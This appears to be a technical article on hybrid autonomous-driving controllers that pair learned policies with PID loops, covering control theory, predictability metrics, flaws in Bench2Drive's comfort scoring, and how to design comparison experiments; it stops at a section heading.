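# Combining learned driving policies with PID control: design, stability and effect on predictability

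## PID loops, learned policies and why engineers combine them

A hybrid driving controller combines a trained neural network with a handwritten feedback rule. The network, or learned policy, maps what the vehicle senses to a decision. The feedback rule is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which corrects a measured error many times a second. A PID controller can hold a car at 10 m/s very accurately, but it can't determine whether that speed is sensible at a particular junction. A network can learn to choose a suitable speed, but its raw commands tend to jitter. Engineers combine the two because they want decisions that suit the situation and commands that are smooth.

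### Feedback and the PID formula

Cruise control is a simple example of feedback in a car. Chrysler first sold it in 1958, as an option on the Imperial, according to Caltech's teaching page *Cruise control*. The device measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. It needs no information about hills or headwinds, because either one slows the car, which increases the difference and opens the throttle further.

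The speed to hold is the target (engineers also say setpoint), and the target minus the measured speed is the error, $e$. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, give the ideal PID command $u$ as

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The gains $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the controller reacts to each form of error. The proportional term responds to the current error, so doubling the error doubles the response. The integral term adds up past error, so even a small error produces a growing command if it persists. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change. Together with the proportional term, it equals $k_p$ times the error that one predicts by straight-line extrapolation $k_d/k_p$ seconds ahead. If a car is 2 m/s too slow but gaining 1 m/s every second, a controller that extrapolates one second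 ahead acts on an error of 1 m/s and eases off early.

Using the derivative to forecast the error amplifies fast measurement noise, so practical controllers filter the derivative or omit it. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms, and 3.7% used all three.

A computer evaluates the formula at intervals of $h$ seconds. The integral becomes a running sum and the derivative becomes a difference:

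$$u_k = k_p e_k + I_k + k_d\,\frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{h}, \qquad I_{k+1} = I_k + k_i h\, e_k$$

The program that Åström and Murray print applies the derivative to the measured speed instead of the error. Otherwise, every sudden change of target would send a spike to the throttle. With $h$ at 0.05 s and $k_d$ at 0.1, a jump of 1 m/s in the target would add 2 m/s² to the command for a single sample. This matters for hybrids because a network may change the target several times a second, while a human driver changes the cruise speed a few times an hour.

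### A car that settles at the wrong speed

Suppose a car's speed $v$ follows $dv/dt = u - 0.1v$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration in m/s² and $0.1v$ is drag. The target speed is 10 m/s, which takes a steady command of 1 m/s² to hold. The controller has only a proportional term, with a gain of 0.5.

From standstill the command starts at 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s² and shrinks as the car speeds up. Acceleration stops when the command equals the drag:

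$$0.5\,(10 - v) = 0.1\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{5}{0.6} \approx 8.33 \text{ m/s}$$

The car's speed stays 1.67 m/s below the target because a proportional controller produces a command only while there is an error, and the car needs some command to overcome drag. The remaining error, as a fraction of the target, is $1/(1 + k_p P(0))$, where $P(0)$ is the final speed per unit of constant command. Here $P(0)$ is 10, so the fraction is 1/6. Raising the gain to 5 reduces the shortfall to about 0.2 m/s, but the initial command becomes 50 m/s², far beyond what any road car can do. High gain also makes oscillation more likely in systems that respond with more lag than this one.

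An integral term with $k_i = 0.09$, switched on once the car has settled at 8.33 m/s, can remove the remaining error without a measurement of the drag. The error, initially 1.67 m/s, accumulates and gradually raises the command. The car is 0.33 m/s short of its target speed after 10 seconds and about 0.10 m/s short after 15. As the error tends to zero, its accumulated sum tends to 11.1 metres, and the integral term tends to 0.09 × 11.1 = 1 m/s², the command needed to offset drag at the target speed.

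More generally, if the command and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the integral would still be growing and the command with it. Åström and Murray point out that this proof does not require the system to be linear. The proof does assume that the system settles, which a badly tuned loop may not do.

It also fails when the command hits a limit (saturation). In the textbook's simulation, a car under cruise control at 20 m/s meets a 6° slope at 5 seconds, and full throttle is barely enough. The integral keeps growing while the car is below its target speed. When the car regains that speed at 25 seconds, the integral still holds the throttle open, so the car overshoots and settles only at about 40 seconds. Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by feeding the difference between the computed command and the possible one back into the integral.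 A policy that sets a speed the car cannot reach would cause windup even on a flat road.

### Steering is a separate problem

Speed control has one error to correct, while steering has at least two, because a car can be to one side of its path, or on the path but pointing the wrong way. Most systems therefore run separate loops for speed and steering. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), which compares driving networks in simulation, sends all their planned paths through the same two PID loops, with a proportional gain of 0.75 for steering and 5.0 for speed.

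A common alternative for steering is the Stanley rule, which takes its name from the Stanford car that won a driverless desert race in 2005. It sets the steering angle to

$$\delta = \theta_e + \arctan\!\left(\frac{K e_{fa}}{v}\right)$$

where $\theta_e$ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, $e_{fa}$ is the sideways distance from the path to the front axle, and $K$ is a gain. Dividing by speed softens the correction on fast roads. With $K = 1$ and the car half a metre off its path, the second term is 5.7° at 5 m/s and 1.4° at 20 m/s. *Fast and Real-time End to End Control in Autonomous Racing Cars* (2021) combines the two classical rules: a network turns camera images into a path, a PID controller works the throttle, and the Stanley rule steers.

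### Policies trained by reward and by imitation

A policy is any rule that turns observations into actions, so a PID controller is a policy in this broad sense. A learned policy differs in that training sets its parameters, which may number in the millions.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies correct answers. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number after each one, the reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total, which Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, write as

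$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{k+1}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $H$ the number of steps, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a penalty 20 steps ahead is weighted at about 36%, so training can favour braking early to avoid a collision still some way off. A plain PID rule accounts for the future only through its straight-line forecast.

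People write the reward, and their mistakes in it carry over to the policy. In *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Li and Chan (2019) penalised lane changes for distance from the new lane's centre, sharp turning movements and time taken. Without the penalty for sharp turning, nothing in training would discourage a violent swerve. Kiran and colleagues cite a simulated bicycle that received extra reward for staying upright and learned to ride in circles instead of reaching its goal.

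Imitation learning replaces the reward with recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network to output what the expert did in the same situation. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also counts inverse reinforcement learning as imitation, although it infers a reward from the recordings instead of copying the actions. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) cloned the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, from about 3.3 hours of driving. The network controls the car directly, outputting throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second with no classical controller behind it. By Kieto's own observation, the car drove for hours without a collision, though it was alone on the road.

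The known weakness of cloning is that small errors compound. A slight drift puts the car in a position the expert never recorded, where the policy's next output is worse. The standard bound on the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows with the square of the number of decisions, and Kieto notes that one minute of driving at 20 Hz contains 1,200 of them.

### Why learned commands jump

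Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, call high-frequency oscillation characteristic of deep reinforcement learning. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to unstable optimisation during training and to noisy observations, and they bound how fast the action $a$ can change:

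$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J\|\left\|\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right\|$$

$J$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its input, $s$ is the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and $\epsilon$ is sensor noise. Output changes caused by $s$ are often legitimate, since commands should change when the road does, but those caused by noise serve no purpose. Suppose a steering network shifts its output by 2 units per metre of sideways position, on a scale where 1 is full lock. Position noise of 5 cm then moves the wheel by a tenth of full lock from one frame to the next. A PID controller amplifies noise too, but an engineer can calculate the amount from its three gains. In a network, $J$ differs from one situation to another, and training for reward alone gives no reason for it to stay small. Ahn and colleagues add that such oscillation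 wears out parts and wastes energy on physical machines.

Some jumps occur because the algorithm can choose only from a fixed set of outputs, such as five steering angles. Kiran and colleagues warn that widely spaced options give jerky or unstable paths.

Cloned networks can have the same fault for a different reason. Their training loss scores each frame separately, so the outputs for two neighbouring frames can both be nearly right and still be inconsistent with each other. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the "more unstable or discontinuous" actions under direct control to this independence between frames.

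### What the classical part might add, and the main doubt

Engineers hope that a classical controller will give them smoother commands, stability, and fewer surprises.

A PID loop can make driving smoother because it can run on fresh speed measurements while the network replans more slowly, and the network's jitter never reaches the pedals directly. This works only if the target speed doesn't jump. With a proportional gain of 0.5, a 2 m/s jump in the target immediately changes the acceleration command by 1 m/s². To address this, Åström and Murray apply the proportional term only to the measured speed and use the target only in the integral term. In their cruise-control simulation, this removes the overshoot and requires much less throttle.

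Stability is a stronger argument, because feedback corrects errors that would otherwise accumulate. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) reports that a network that output a whole series of raw commands drove worse than one that predicted a single step, and suggests that the lack of feedback was the reason. Classical loops are also supported by stability theory, though its proofs rely on assumptions that a learned component may violate.

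An engineer can inspect a planned path before the car moves. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) listed easier interpretation and independence from the car's geometry as advantages of predicting waypoints, the points the car should pass through. By 2026 trajectory output had become the dominant choice in research, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), partly because software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road. Whether this makes the car more predictable depends on how one measures predictability.

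The main doubt about combining them is that a PID loop can follow a bad decision perfectly. Imitation-trained policies that receive the car's speed as an input sometimes learn that a stopped car stays stopped, a fault that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists as the inertia problem. When a traffic light turns green, such a policy may keep sending the PID loop a target speed of 0 m/s. The car's speed is also 0 m/s, so the error is zero, the throttle stays shut, and the car blocks the road.

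Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Planning* that learned plans often jump in speed and disagree from one update to the next. A controller that relies only on the plan inherits these faults. They replaced the hand-tuned tracking controller with a learned one, which nearly halved mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in simulation with imitation training. This result shows that the classical controller is not always the smoother part of the system.

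The PID controller can also make a learned policy look better than it is, so a hybrid's good score may be weak evidence of how well its network drives. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined the default PID controller of Bench2Drive, a set of simulated test routes, and found that it sometimes discards the steering derived from the network's path and aims at the next route point instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

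### Four ways to join the parts

Industrial plants have long used layers in which an advanced controller hands targets to PID loops below it, and the most common driving hybrid copies that pattern. Researchers have tried three others as well:

- **The policy sets the target:** the network outputs a path, speed or gap, and a tracking loop produces the steering, throttle and brake commands that follow it.
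- **The policy sets the gains:** the classical formula computes the command while networks supply the numbers in it, as in the 2019 lane-change work of Wang and colleagues.
- **The policy adds a correction:** a classical controller computes a complete command, and the network adds a learned amount to it.
- **The classical controller replaces the policy when a check fails:** in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026), for instance, PID speed control can take over after 20 seconds at standstill if the network is braking against its own plan to move.

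This list does not include classical controllers used only to train a learned policy. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025) describes a steering policy that learns with help from a controller combining PID with model predictive control, which optimises commands over a short simulated future. The researchers can detach that controller for testing, leaving the network to steer alone.

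## Deciding what predictable driving means and how to test for it

"Predictable" can mean at least five things about a driving controller: its commands are smooth, the car stays close to its target, retraining produces a policy that drives similarly, the car behaves the same way on unfamiliar roads, and dangerous events are rare. A controller can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a PID loop that holds 14 m/s through a red light gives a smooth ride with almost no tracking error, but it is dangerous. Anyone who calls a hybrid more predictable therefore needs to say which property improved, and each property needs its own measure.

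### Five properties and their measures

Engineers measure smoothness either in the car's motion or in the commands behind it. For motion the usual measure is jerk, $j$, which a program computes from accelerations $a$ logged every $h$ seconds. For commands it is the average change per step, $D$, over $N$ samples of a command $u$ such as the steering:

$$j_k = \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{h}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=2}^{N}\left|u_k - u_{k-1}\right|$$

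The two measures can conflict. A steering command that flips between +0.05 and −0.05 of full lock on every frame has a $D$ of 0.1, but the car's mass absorbs most of the movement and passengers may feel little. Both measures also depend on how the data is logged. If noise makes two neighbouring acceleration readings differ by 0.2 m/s², the computed jerk at 20 Hz is 4 m/s³. A steady turn of the wheel changes the command half as much per step at 20 Hz as at 10 Hz. Figures for two controllers are therefore comparable only if they use the same sampling rate and noise filter. A parked car gets zero, the best possible score, on both measures, so it is also worth checking that the car moved.

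For tracking error the useful number is the largest gap between the target $r$ and the measured value $y$:

$$E_{\max} = \max_k \left|r_k - y_k\right|$$

The average error can be small even if the car swings wide in one bend. Speed, sideways distance and heading each need their own $E_{\max}$, and the error is bounded if it stays under a stated limit in every test run. The error must be measured from the controller's own target, because distance from a human driver's recorded path doesn't show how closely the controller follows that target. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), an article about a driving challenge it runs with partners, compares two plans with a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 m from the recording, while one that swerves 1.8 m and leaves the road is only 0.90 m away.

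The standard deviation across seeds measures consistency between training runs, where a seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) ran each trained network for 60 test episodes per unfamiliar town, but treated the seed, not the episode, as the independent unit. This is the right choice because running more episodes with one network doesn't show how much results vary between networks. With $n$ seeds, mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five.

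A single learned driving policy can also vary from one drive to the next. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of one hard-braking scenario in CARLA with each of two expert drivers. The rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, repeated its speed profile exactly. The speeds of Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. That is a lot of variation for a following driver to anticipate, but results from one scenario and two drivers can't show that learned policies in general are erratic.

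Behaviour on new roads is easiest to express as a gap, which is the value of any of the other measures on familiar roads minus its value on unfamiliar ones. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) ran 100 familiar and 100 altered episodes per configuration, using the same routes and random seeds for every model to compare them episode by episode.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, get closer to the everyday meaning of "predictable" by varying one measured quantity at a time. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 m to zero and recorded whether each driver attempted it. TFv6, an imitation-trained network, had even odds of attempting a gap of 2.82 m (95% interval 2.59 to 3.06 m). In another test, fourteen different objects each stuck out half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 m free. TFv6 passed twelve of the objects in all 36 runs,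 but would not pass a vending machine or a plastic chair in two runs out of three each. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the geometry, and averaging results over routes would hide it.

Measuring rare dangerous events requires a count of collisions per run or per kilometre, with an upper confidence limit. The limit matters more than the count, for arithmetic reasons explained at the end of this section.

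### Bench2Drive and its scores

Published studies rarely report all five. Much of the recent evidence on networks with PID loops comes from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on CARLA. It has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one of 44 kinds of hazard, and groups the routes by five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying signs. The tests are closed-loop, so the car's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

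The main result is the Driving Score. For route $i$, let $RC_i$ be the percentage of the route completed and $p_{ij}$ the penalty factor for the $j$-th infraction. Over $n$ routes,

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list the factors that multiply a driving score after each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route after hitting one vehicle and running one light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. They also describe two scoring protocols. CARLA's includes a penalty factor for driving slowly, while Bench2Drive's omits it and allows more time. The same model scores 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under the other, so scores from different papers shouldn't be compared without checking which protocol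 each used.

The benchmark has three other scores. Success Rate is the share of routes completed in time without an infraction. Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's, averaged over 20 checkpoints. Comfort is supposed to measure smoothness.

Short routes keep multiplied penalties from rewarding a car for stopping early. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that a car with a constant infraction rate can lower its Driving Score by driving further. With one vehicle collision per kilometre on a 10 km route, a car that stops after 2 km scores about 7, and one that finishes scores 0.6.

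The Driving Score is a poor guide to predictability even on short routes, because it can pay to push through. When the parked cars in the test by Bulat and colleagues left too little room, the correct action was to stop. Three drivers stopped every time and averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A network that never stopped, and hit the cars every time, averaged 52.2. (Another that never stopped averaged 36.1, so pushing through doesn't always pay.)

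### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

*Comfortably Stuck*, which researchers at BMW and two universities released in October 2026, found that comfort scores mostly measure how long the car stands still. They may therefore be a poor test of whether a PID loop has made a network's driving smoother, even though they seem the obvious one.

Bench2Drive takes its comfort test from another benchmark, nuPlan. The test checks six quantities against limits fitted to human driving: acceleration along and across the car, jerk along the car and in total, how fast the car turns, and how fast that turning rate changes. It splits each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable only if every frame passes all six checks. A route's score is the share of its segments that are comfortable.

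The code had several errors. It assumed 10 frames a second where CARLA logs 20, which makes jerk wrong by a factor of two. It compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, a factor of about 57. It used a smoothed turning rate as turning acceleration. Its smoothing window was too short, and it smoothed each one-second piece separately, which created false spikes at the edges. As a result, a moving car failed in almost every one-second piece, while a stationary car always passed. A car that drives for 5 seconds and then stays stuck for 55 scores at least 92% on that route.

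The researchers corrected the code and smoothed each drive as a whole before dividing it up. They also replaced the one-second segments with 100 equal lengths of road, each 1 or 2 m long. Waiting no longer adds anything, because a stationary car covers no road. They then re-ran eight drivers on all 220 routes. Six are networks that work from sensor data, which researchers typically train on an expert's recorded paths. The other two, CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, and the rule-based PDM-Lite, receive the true state of the scene from the simulator.

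| Driver | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) | Efficiency | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Code corrected | Corrected, per distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.58 | 10.96 | 135.20 | 45.67 | 39.28 | 79.06 | 72.93 |
| VAD | 46.18 | 17.89 | 152.69 | 47.64 | 45.95 | 56.84 | 37.21 |
| Orion | 75.33 | 51.14 | 151.69 | 23.07 | 14.76 | 70.24 | 75.98 |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 57.27 | 177.60 | 24.76 | 22.81 | 61.36 | 71.84 |
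| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.00 | 211.98 | 7.08 | 7.75 | 23.50 | 50.28 |
| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.23 | 225.91 | 32.16 | 31.71 | 36.80 | 25.86 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.91 | 207.17 | 19.83 | 19.58 | 25.97 | 29.20 |
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 91.19 | 250.80 | 20.43 | 22.77 | 32.57 | 35.82 |

Across the eight policies, the original comfort score correlates with time spent stationary at r = 0.97. Correcting the code alone lowers the correlation to 0.66, and scoring by distance lowers it to 0.06. The researchers acknowledge that scoring by distance almost guarantees a low correlation. SimLingo falls from third to last in the rankings, and SparseDriveV2 rises from last to fourth.

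The original scoring also created a strong apparent trade-off between comfort and good driving, with comfort falling as Driving Score rose (r = −0.73). Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found the same correlation over twenty published methods. Under the distance-based score it weakens to −0.42, and speed explains the remaining correlation. Faster drivers are less comfortable (r = −0.69) and have higher Driving Scores (r = 0.85), partly because cars that stall or crawl don't finish. To control for speed, the researchers subtracted the values predicted by Efficiency alone from each driver's comfort and Driving Score, then correlated the remainders. The distance-based score then gives r = +0.45, but eight unrelated points would produce a correlation this strong by chance about one time in three. The original score gives −0.80. With only eight drivers, the data can't rule out a weaker trade-off.

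Of the eight drivers, CaRL was the most comfortable for its speed. It scored 17.9 points higher on comfort than expected from its Efficiency, although its reward had no comfort term. This is some evidence against the expectation that reinforcement learning gives a rough ride, but CaRL is only one driver, and the score measures the car's motion, not the driver's commands.

Original Comfort scores are not evidence that a hybrid is smoother, and even the corrected score needs careful interpretation. It keeps nuPlan's limits, which describe ordinary driving, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observe that Bench2Drive's hazards often require hard braking or a sharp swerve. A necessary emergency stop still fails the check, and exceeding a limit slightly counts the same as exceeding it by a lot. Mean jerk and command change per step, reported with the time spent stationary, would be more informative.

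### When the controller steers for the network

*Comfortably Stuck* also finds that Bench2Drive's default PID controller can replace the network's steering. The controller computes one steering angle toward a point about 4 m ahead on the network's path and another toward the next route point, known as the target point. It uses the angle to the target point whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. This rule was meant to reduce wobble on straight roads, but it can cancel a swerve around an obstacle, because the swerve needs a large angle and the target point usually lies straight ahead. It can also pull a drifting car back to the route before the network has to correct its own error.

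The researchers turned this replacement off and re-tested on Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. They then also corrected the target points, because they were much further away in testing (a median of 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD) than in training (4.9 m). For comparison, they ran a driver that ignores all sensors, holds a speed of 5 m/s and steers toward the target point.

| Driving Score on Dev10 | Default controller | Replacement off | Replacement off, target points corrected |
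|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant 5 m/s, no sensors | 48.57 | not applicable | not applicable |

UniAD's Success Rate fell from 30% to zero when it had to steer for itself, while VAD's stayed at 30%. Ten routes is a small test, and CARLA scores vary between runs. Bulat and colleagues repeated one route with the same settings and got scores of 53.7 and 32.2. If every route varied that much independently, the average over ten would still move by about 7 points. UniAD's fall of 34 points is much larger than that, but the gains of 6 or 7 points from correcting the target points could be run-to-run variation.

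The two networks score about equally well under the default controller, so the standard result doesn't show that one of them depends on the controller's own steering. UniAD's 53 points can't be split into 34 from the controller and 19 from the network, because the network's task changes when the replacement is turned off. The replacement keeps the car mostly well centred, and without it the network has to cope with the results of its own drift, which is harder. Credit is also difficult to assign because the sensorless driver came within five points of both networks, which means that following the route accounts for most of what Dev10 rewards, whether the network or the controller does it.

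The finding also weakens the argument that engineers can inspect a planned path before the car moves, because inspection helps only if the controller follows the path. In frames where the controller steers toward a different point, someone who reads the plan correctly will still predict the wrong movement. The researchers recommend that a controller never overwrite the network's steering, and that published results under the default controller also include the score without this replacement. A hybrid designed to override its network should at least log how often it does so.

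### A comparison with four arms

Turning off one of a controller's rules shows only that rule's effect. To measure the contribution of the whole classical part, an experiment needs four arms: the policy alone, with the network controlling the steering and pedals directly; the classical controller alone, following the route by hand-written rules; the hybrid; and the policy with a plain smoothing filter.

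People tend to leave out the filter. A simple one mixes the network's new command $a_k$ with the previous output:

$$u_k = \alpha\,a_k + (1-\alpha)\,u_{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, commands that jitter independently from frame to frame change only about 15% as much per step as they did unfiltered. But at 20 Hz the filter lags a steadily changing command by four frames, or 0.2 s, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. It also can't correct errors, because it has no target to measure them against. If a hybrid does no better than this filter, its PID loop has only added smoothing that a simpler method could provide.

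| Arms compared | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Hybrid and policy alone | The whole effect of adding the classical controller, smoothing included |
| Hybrid and filtered policy | What feedback adds beyond smoothing |
| Hybrid and classical controller alone | What learning adds |
| Filtered policy and policy alone | How much roughness a filter removes, and what its delay costs |
| Policy alone and classical controller alone | Whether these routes need learned decisions at all |
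| Filtered policy and classical controller alone | Whether learning still helps when both arms give smooth commands |

The comparison between the hybrid and the filtered policy is most informative if the experimenter picks $\alpha$ so that both have the same command change per step. Any remaining difference in tracking or collisions then has to come from something other than smoothness.

All arms should drive the same routes, and the learned ones should have the same sensors and the same training budget, counted in simulator steps or hours of recordings. Tuning effort needs a limit too, because if an engineer spends a month on the hybrid's gains and an afternoon on the filter, the results will reflect that difference in effort. The challenge that KE:SAI describes handles this by giving each team the same fixed number of official submissions, on private scenes from ten countries. Each network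 must also be trained in the setup in which it will drive, because a network trained to output paths can't directly output pedal commands, and one trained without the filter has had no practice with the filter's delay.

Results from separate papers are no substitute for a direct comparison. In *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026) trained a direct-control network by imitation, and it reached a higher Driving Score than several path-predicting networks. Because the networks differ in design as well as in output, this result doesn't show whether a PID loop would have helped or hurt.

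### How many seeds and how many runs

Each learned arm needs several training seeds, and each trained network needs several drives. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained each configuration with three seeds and evaluated each network nine times. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues evaluated each model three times with different seeds, so their standard deviations describe variation between drives and not between training runs.

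Studies often use three seeds, which is rarely enough. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a path-predicting network, reports this limitation more openly than most. Over 220 Bench2Drive routes per seed, the network beat a close variant of itself in all three matched pairs, by an average of 0.60 points of Driving Score, but the 95% interval ran from −0.47 to 1.67. A sign test, which counts only who won each pair, can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, because one side or the other would win all three by chance that often. The smallest result that reaches p < 0.05 is six wins out of six.

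Comparing six pairs of arms on five properties takes 30 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* applies Holm's correction, which here would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. A sign test would need eleven straight wins to meet that threshold. Naming one or two main comparisons in advance reduces the number of runs needed.

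Collisions are harder still, because a good driver has few of them. Suppose a car has a collision with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A car that completes Bench2Drive's 220 routes without a collision could therefore still have a collision rate as high as 1.4% per route. The routes total about 33 km, so that rate is equivalent to one collision every 11 km. Lowering the upper limit to less than one collision per thousand runs would require 3,000 runs without a collision.

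Comparing two arms also takes many runs. In one pass, *MOVER* recorded vehicle collisions on 9 of 220 routes, or 4.1% (95% interval roughly 2.2% to 7.6%). An experiment needs about 1,140 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%. In a separate test on recorded data, the same paper reported 18 predicted collisions against 29 for a variant, a 38% reduction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

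Repeating the same routes to reach such numbers may not give the independent runs that the bound of $3/n$ requires. When Bulat and colleagues repeated a CARLA run, the drives matched exactly until a collision and diverged only afterwards. If a driver always reacts identically, a second collision-free run with the same traffic may copy the first and add no information. The runs therefore need to differ in traffic, weather or roads.

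An experimenter can learn more from each run by logging the smallest clearance, which gives a measurement from all 220 routes instead of only the nine or so that end in a crash. In a narrow-corridor test by Bulat and colleagues, three networks made 42 passes without contact. In 15 of them, the car cleared a barrier by less than the 0.13 m that the researchers allow for a mirror, but those passes still earned Driving Scores of 86 to 97.

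## The policy chooses a path or speed and a PID loop follows it

In the most common hybrid, the network outputs waypoints and a PID controller computes steering, throttle and brake commands meant to take the car through them. The code between the two also affects how the car drives. It reduces a path of perhaps 30 points to one target speed and one direction, and it determines whether the car slows down by braking or just by reducing throttle.

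### From waypoints to pedals

The appendix of *Bench2Drive-Plan* describes Bench2Drive's default controller in enough detail to work through by hand. Wu and colleagues used the controller's six gains in 2022 and had copied them from an earlier driving network.

The controller receives $N$ waypoints, $p_1$ to $p_N$, a tenth of a second apart, and computes a target speed from the average gap between them:

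$$v_{des} = \frac{10}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left\|p_{i+1}-p_i\right\|$$

The factor of 10 turns metres per tenth of a second into metres per second, so waypoints 0.50 m apart mean 5 m/s.

A PID loop sets the throttle from the speed error, $v_{des} - v$, with gains of 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The program clips the error at 0.25 m/s and the throttle at 0.75, where 1 is a fully pressed pedal. The proportional term alone reaches that cap at an error of 0.75/5.0 = 0.15 m/s, about half a kilometre per hour, so larger errors don't increase the throttle further.

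A separate rule applies the brake when the target speed is below 0.4 m/s or the car's speed is more than 1.1 times the target. The car mostly coasts when its speed is between 1 and 1.1 times the target. A final rule cuts the throttle whenever the car exceeds 5 m/s.

For a car travelling at 4.8 m/s, the rules give these commands:

| Average waypoint gap (m) | Target speed (m/s) | Speed error (m/s) | Throttle from proportional term | Speed ÷ target | Brake |
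|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 6.00 | 1.20, clipped to 0.25 | 0.75 (cap) | 0.800 | off |
| 0.495 | 4.95 | 0.15 | 0.75 (cap) | 0.970 | off |
| 0.485 | 4.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.990 | off |
| 0.480 | 4.80 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | off |
| 0.440 | 4.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.091 | off |
| 0.435 | 4.35 | −0.45 | 0 | 1.103 | on |

Only 6 cm of waypoint spacing separates the strongest throttle from the brake.

For steering, the program picks a waypoint about 4 m ahead as the aim point and feeds its direction into a second PID loop, with gains of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3. (The version that *Comfortably Stuck* tested can steer toward the route's target point instead.) The 4 m distance limits the effect of noise, because moving the aim point 20 cm sideways changes its direction by only 2.9°. But a slow plan may not reach that far. At 0.5 m/s, a three-second plan is only about 1.5 m long, so the last waypoint becomes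 the aim point and the same 20 cm shift changes its direction by 7.6°.

Both loops keep a window of the last 40 errors, which is two seconds at 20 Hz. The window limits windup because old errors drop out. It also removes the guarantee that a settled error is zero, because a windowed integral stops growing when the error is constant. The leftover speed error is small because the gain is high, at 5.0. If the car needs a throttle of 0.3 to hold its speed, the shortfall is at most 0.3/5.0 = 0.06 m/s.

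The window may matter more in steering. On a bend with a 10 m radius, the aim point stays 11.5° from the heading of a car that follows the path. If the program averages the errors in the window, the integral term starts near zero and takes two seconds to match the proportional term. The steering command would double during the bend even though the angle had not changed. A quarter turn at this radius takes 3.1 seconds at 5 m/s, so the car would tend to run wide early in the turn and still have some steering applied after it.

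### How jitter in the plan reaches the pedals

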